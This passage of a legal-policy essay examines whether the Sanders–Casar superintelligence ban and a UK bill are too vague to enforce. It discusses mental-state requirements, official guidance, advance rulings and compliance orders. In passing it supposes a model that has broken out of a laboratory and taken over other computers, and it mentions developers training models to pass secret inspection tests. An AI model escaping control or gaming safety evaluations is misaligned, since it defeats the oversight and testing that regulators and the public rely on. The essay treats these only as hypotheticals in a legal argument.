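The Sanders–Casar bill's pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would easily survive a challenge for vagueness, since a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. But the official summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3 also describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. If the law punishes circumvention, the limit could become vague, because a developer that deliberately stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations can't be sure whether it has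 obeyed the limit or evaded it. A drafter should list the forbidden methods of circumvention, such as splitting one training run into several.

The catastrophe part of the bill's definition of superintelligence is much more open to a vagueness challenge. A jury would have to imagine how a system might destroy or disempower humanity, estimate whether it could succeed and decide whether its capabilities were "sufficient". As in *Johnson*, it is unclear both how to make the estimate and how much is enough.

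Prosecutors could reasonably answer that an AI case would concern a real model with real test results, whereas judges in *Johnson* had to imagine a typical crime. That difference brings the clause closer to the laws on "substantial risk" that the Supreme Court accepted. The answer is strong if the model has already broken out of a laboratory and taken over other computers, but weaker if the evidence consists of benchmark scores, because the jury would still have to imagine how a model with those scores would cause a catastrophe.

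The other part of the definition, about exceeding humans in most domains, doesn't require predicting a disaster, but it is uncertain in two ways, because the jury must choose both the people and the domains for the comparison. It also invites arbitrary enforcement. If two companies released equally capable models and the government charged only the one whose chief executive had criticized the president, a judge would have trouble finding anything in the definition that distinguished the two companies. The bill's separate ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence may be the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, since almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence.

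The UK bill would have to satisfy Article 7, and the reasoning in *Cantoni* would help it do so. AI developers employ lawyers and some of the world's best experts, so a court would expect them to investigate doubtful cases. But legal advice helps most when a company knows the facts and is unsure of the law. The supermarket manager in *Cantoni* knew that he was selling vitamin C. The example model's developer doesn't know before training how much better the model will become at hacking, and a lawyer can't tell it. The bill's test also depends on whether an expert would consider the improvement "meaningful", and experts could honestly disagree about that.

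British courts have tolerated very open-ended criminal standards. Gross negligence manslaughter also carries a maximum of life imprisonment, and the jury decides whether the negligence was bad enough to be a crime. In *R v Misra and Srivastava* (2004), the court rejected an argument by two doctors who had failed to treat a patient's fatal infection that the offence was too uncertain under Article 7. In such cases, however, somebody has died and the jury can look at what the defendant did, whereas the UK bill can punish a developer for a risk that never led to harm.

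An American court can refuse to enforce a vague criminal law, so bad drafting could leave the United States without its ban. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the convention, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it, and developers would face uncertainty in the meantime.

### What can rescue a broad term

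Supporters of a broad ban can reply that the law already contains many vague crimes and has ways of making them fair. One is to punish only people with a guilty state of mind. Chemists kept altering synthetic drugs slightly to stay off the list of illegal ones, so in 1986 Congress passed a law that also covers drugs "substantially similar" to those listed. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a dealer knew the substance was a controlled one or knew the features that made it similar. The court explained that requiring this knowledge reduces the worry about vagueness.

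This works less well when knowing all the features doesn't settle the answer. OpenAI knows GPT-6 Astra's test scores in detail but still couldn't be sure whether the model exceeds humans in most domains. It would be fully protected only if conviction required proof that it knew its act was illegal. Senator Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), which would ban trade in AI technology with China, comes close by punishing people who "willfully" break the ban. In American criminal law, that word usually means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful. If a safety ban had this requirement, a developer who sincerely believed that its system wasn't superintelligent would escape punishment.

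The Sanders–Casar bill has a lower requirement. According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers and people outside companies could go to prison for up to 20 years if they violate the law recklessly. Ordinary engineers seem to be safer under this wording than their managers. The company itself could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and stop doing business permanently. A court can't easily reverse such a penalty if a later case shows that the company had read the law correctly.

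The penalty clause of S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, sets only a daily fine and doesn't mention the violator's state of mind (as reproduced on congress.wiki). This omission is easier to defend for a duty to join a testing program, because a company knows whether it has joined.

The UK bill uses "reckless" in an unusually wide sense. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread to the building. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a person is reckless only if they are aware of the risk. Under the bill, a developer can be reckless if it never gave the risk due consideration but a reasonable person with its expertise would have. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment both for a person who sets out to build a superintelligence and for one who carelessly fails to notice the danger. The judge must consider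 the offender's role and seniority, but only when choosing the sentence.

Junior staff also have less protection than in the American bill. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offense is treated as having committed that offense. An individual can avoid liability by showing that they did not intend to take part in such activities, had no reasonable way of knowing about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. An engineer who started the example model's reinforcement learning knew that it included attacks on simulated networks, so this defense would probably fail.

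Official guidance can also make a broad term fairer, and legislatures may let officials fill in the details of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, because Congress had limited the power to imminent dangers and listed what the Attorney General must consider. The US Department of AI could similarly publish a list of domains and tests. But the pause would begin before the department existed, so developers would at first have nobody to ask.

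The UK bill requires guidance to help companies that supply computing power recognize suspicious customers, but it requires none for developers on what counts as a crime. The precautions it requires would give developers some practical instructions, but following them isn't a complete defense. The bill would be fairer if following them were a complete defense to the reckless offense. Inspectors could also test a model without letting the developer watch or keep the detailed results. This secrecy stops developers from training models to pass, but it also stops an honest developer from running the same test beforehand. A drafter could publish a set of practice tests and keep only the final ones secret.

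Developers would benefit most from advance rulings. Under US law on foreign bribery, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which must reply within 30 days. If the department approves, a court will presume that the deal was legal unless prosecutors prove otherwise. An AI developer could submit its training plan in the same way. The Sanders–Casar bill has a partial version of this in its pre-development plans and final approvals, but the UK bill has nothing similar.

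| Protection | Sanders–Casar bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty state of mind | Recklessness for prison terms | Intention or a wide form of recklessness |
| Official guidance | Rules from the new department, after the pause has begun | Required precautions, but no guidance on the offenses |
| Advance ruling | Partly, through review of plans and approval of systems | None |
| Protection for people who report mistakes | Not a main feature of the bill | Yes, but possibly three months late |

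The scheme in the last row is meant to encourage developers to report accidental breaches without fear of prosecution. The minister would have six months after the bill became law to create it, but the offenses would take effect after three months. A developer that discovered a sudden jump in its model's hacking ability in the fourth month might have good reason not to report it, because the scheme might not exist yet.

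A legislature could avoid much of the vagueness problem by making the crime a refusal to obey an order. A regulator would first apply the broad standard and tell one developer, in writing, to stop a named training run. Anyone who continued would know exactly what the law forbade. The UK bill's emergency directions work like this, and people who ignore them without a reasonable excuse face up to two years in prison. For the example model, the minister could order an end to reinforcement learning on network attacks without proving that the model was close to superintelligence. The order might come too late if a model became dangerous between two inspections, and it wouldn't reach a laboratory that the regulator didn't know about. A drafter could therefore reserve the long prison terms for people who hide training runs or lie to inspectors, since those offences are much easier to define than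 superintelligence.
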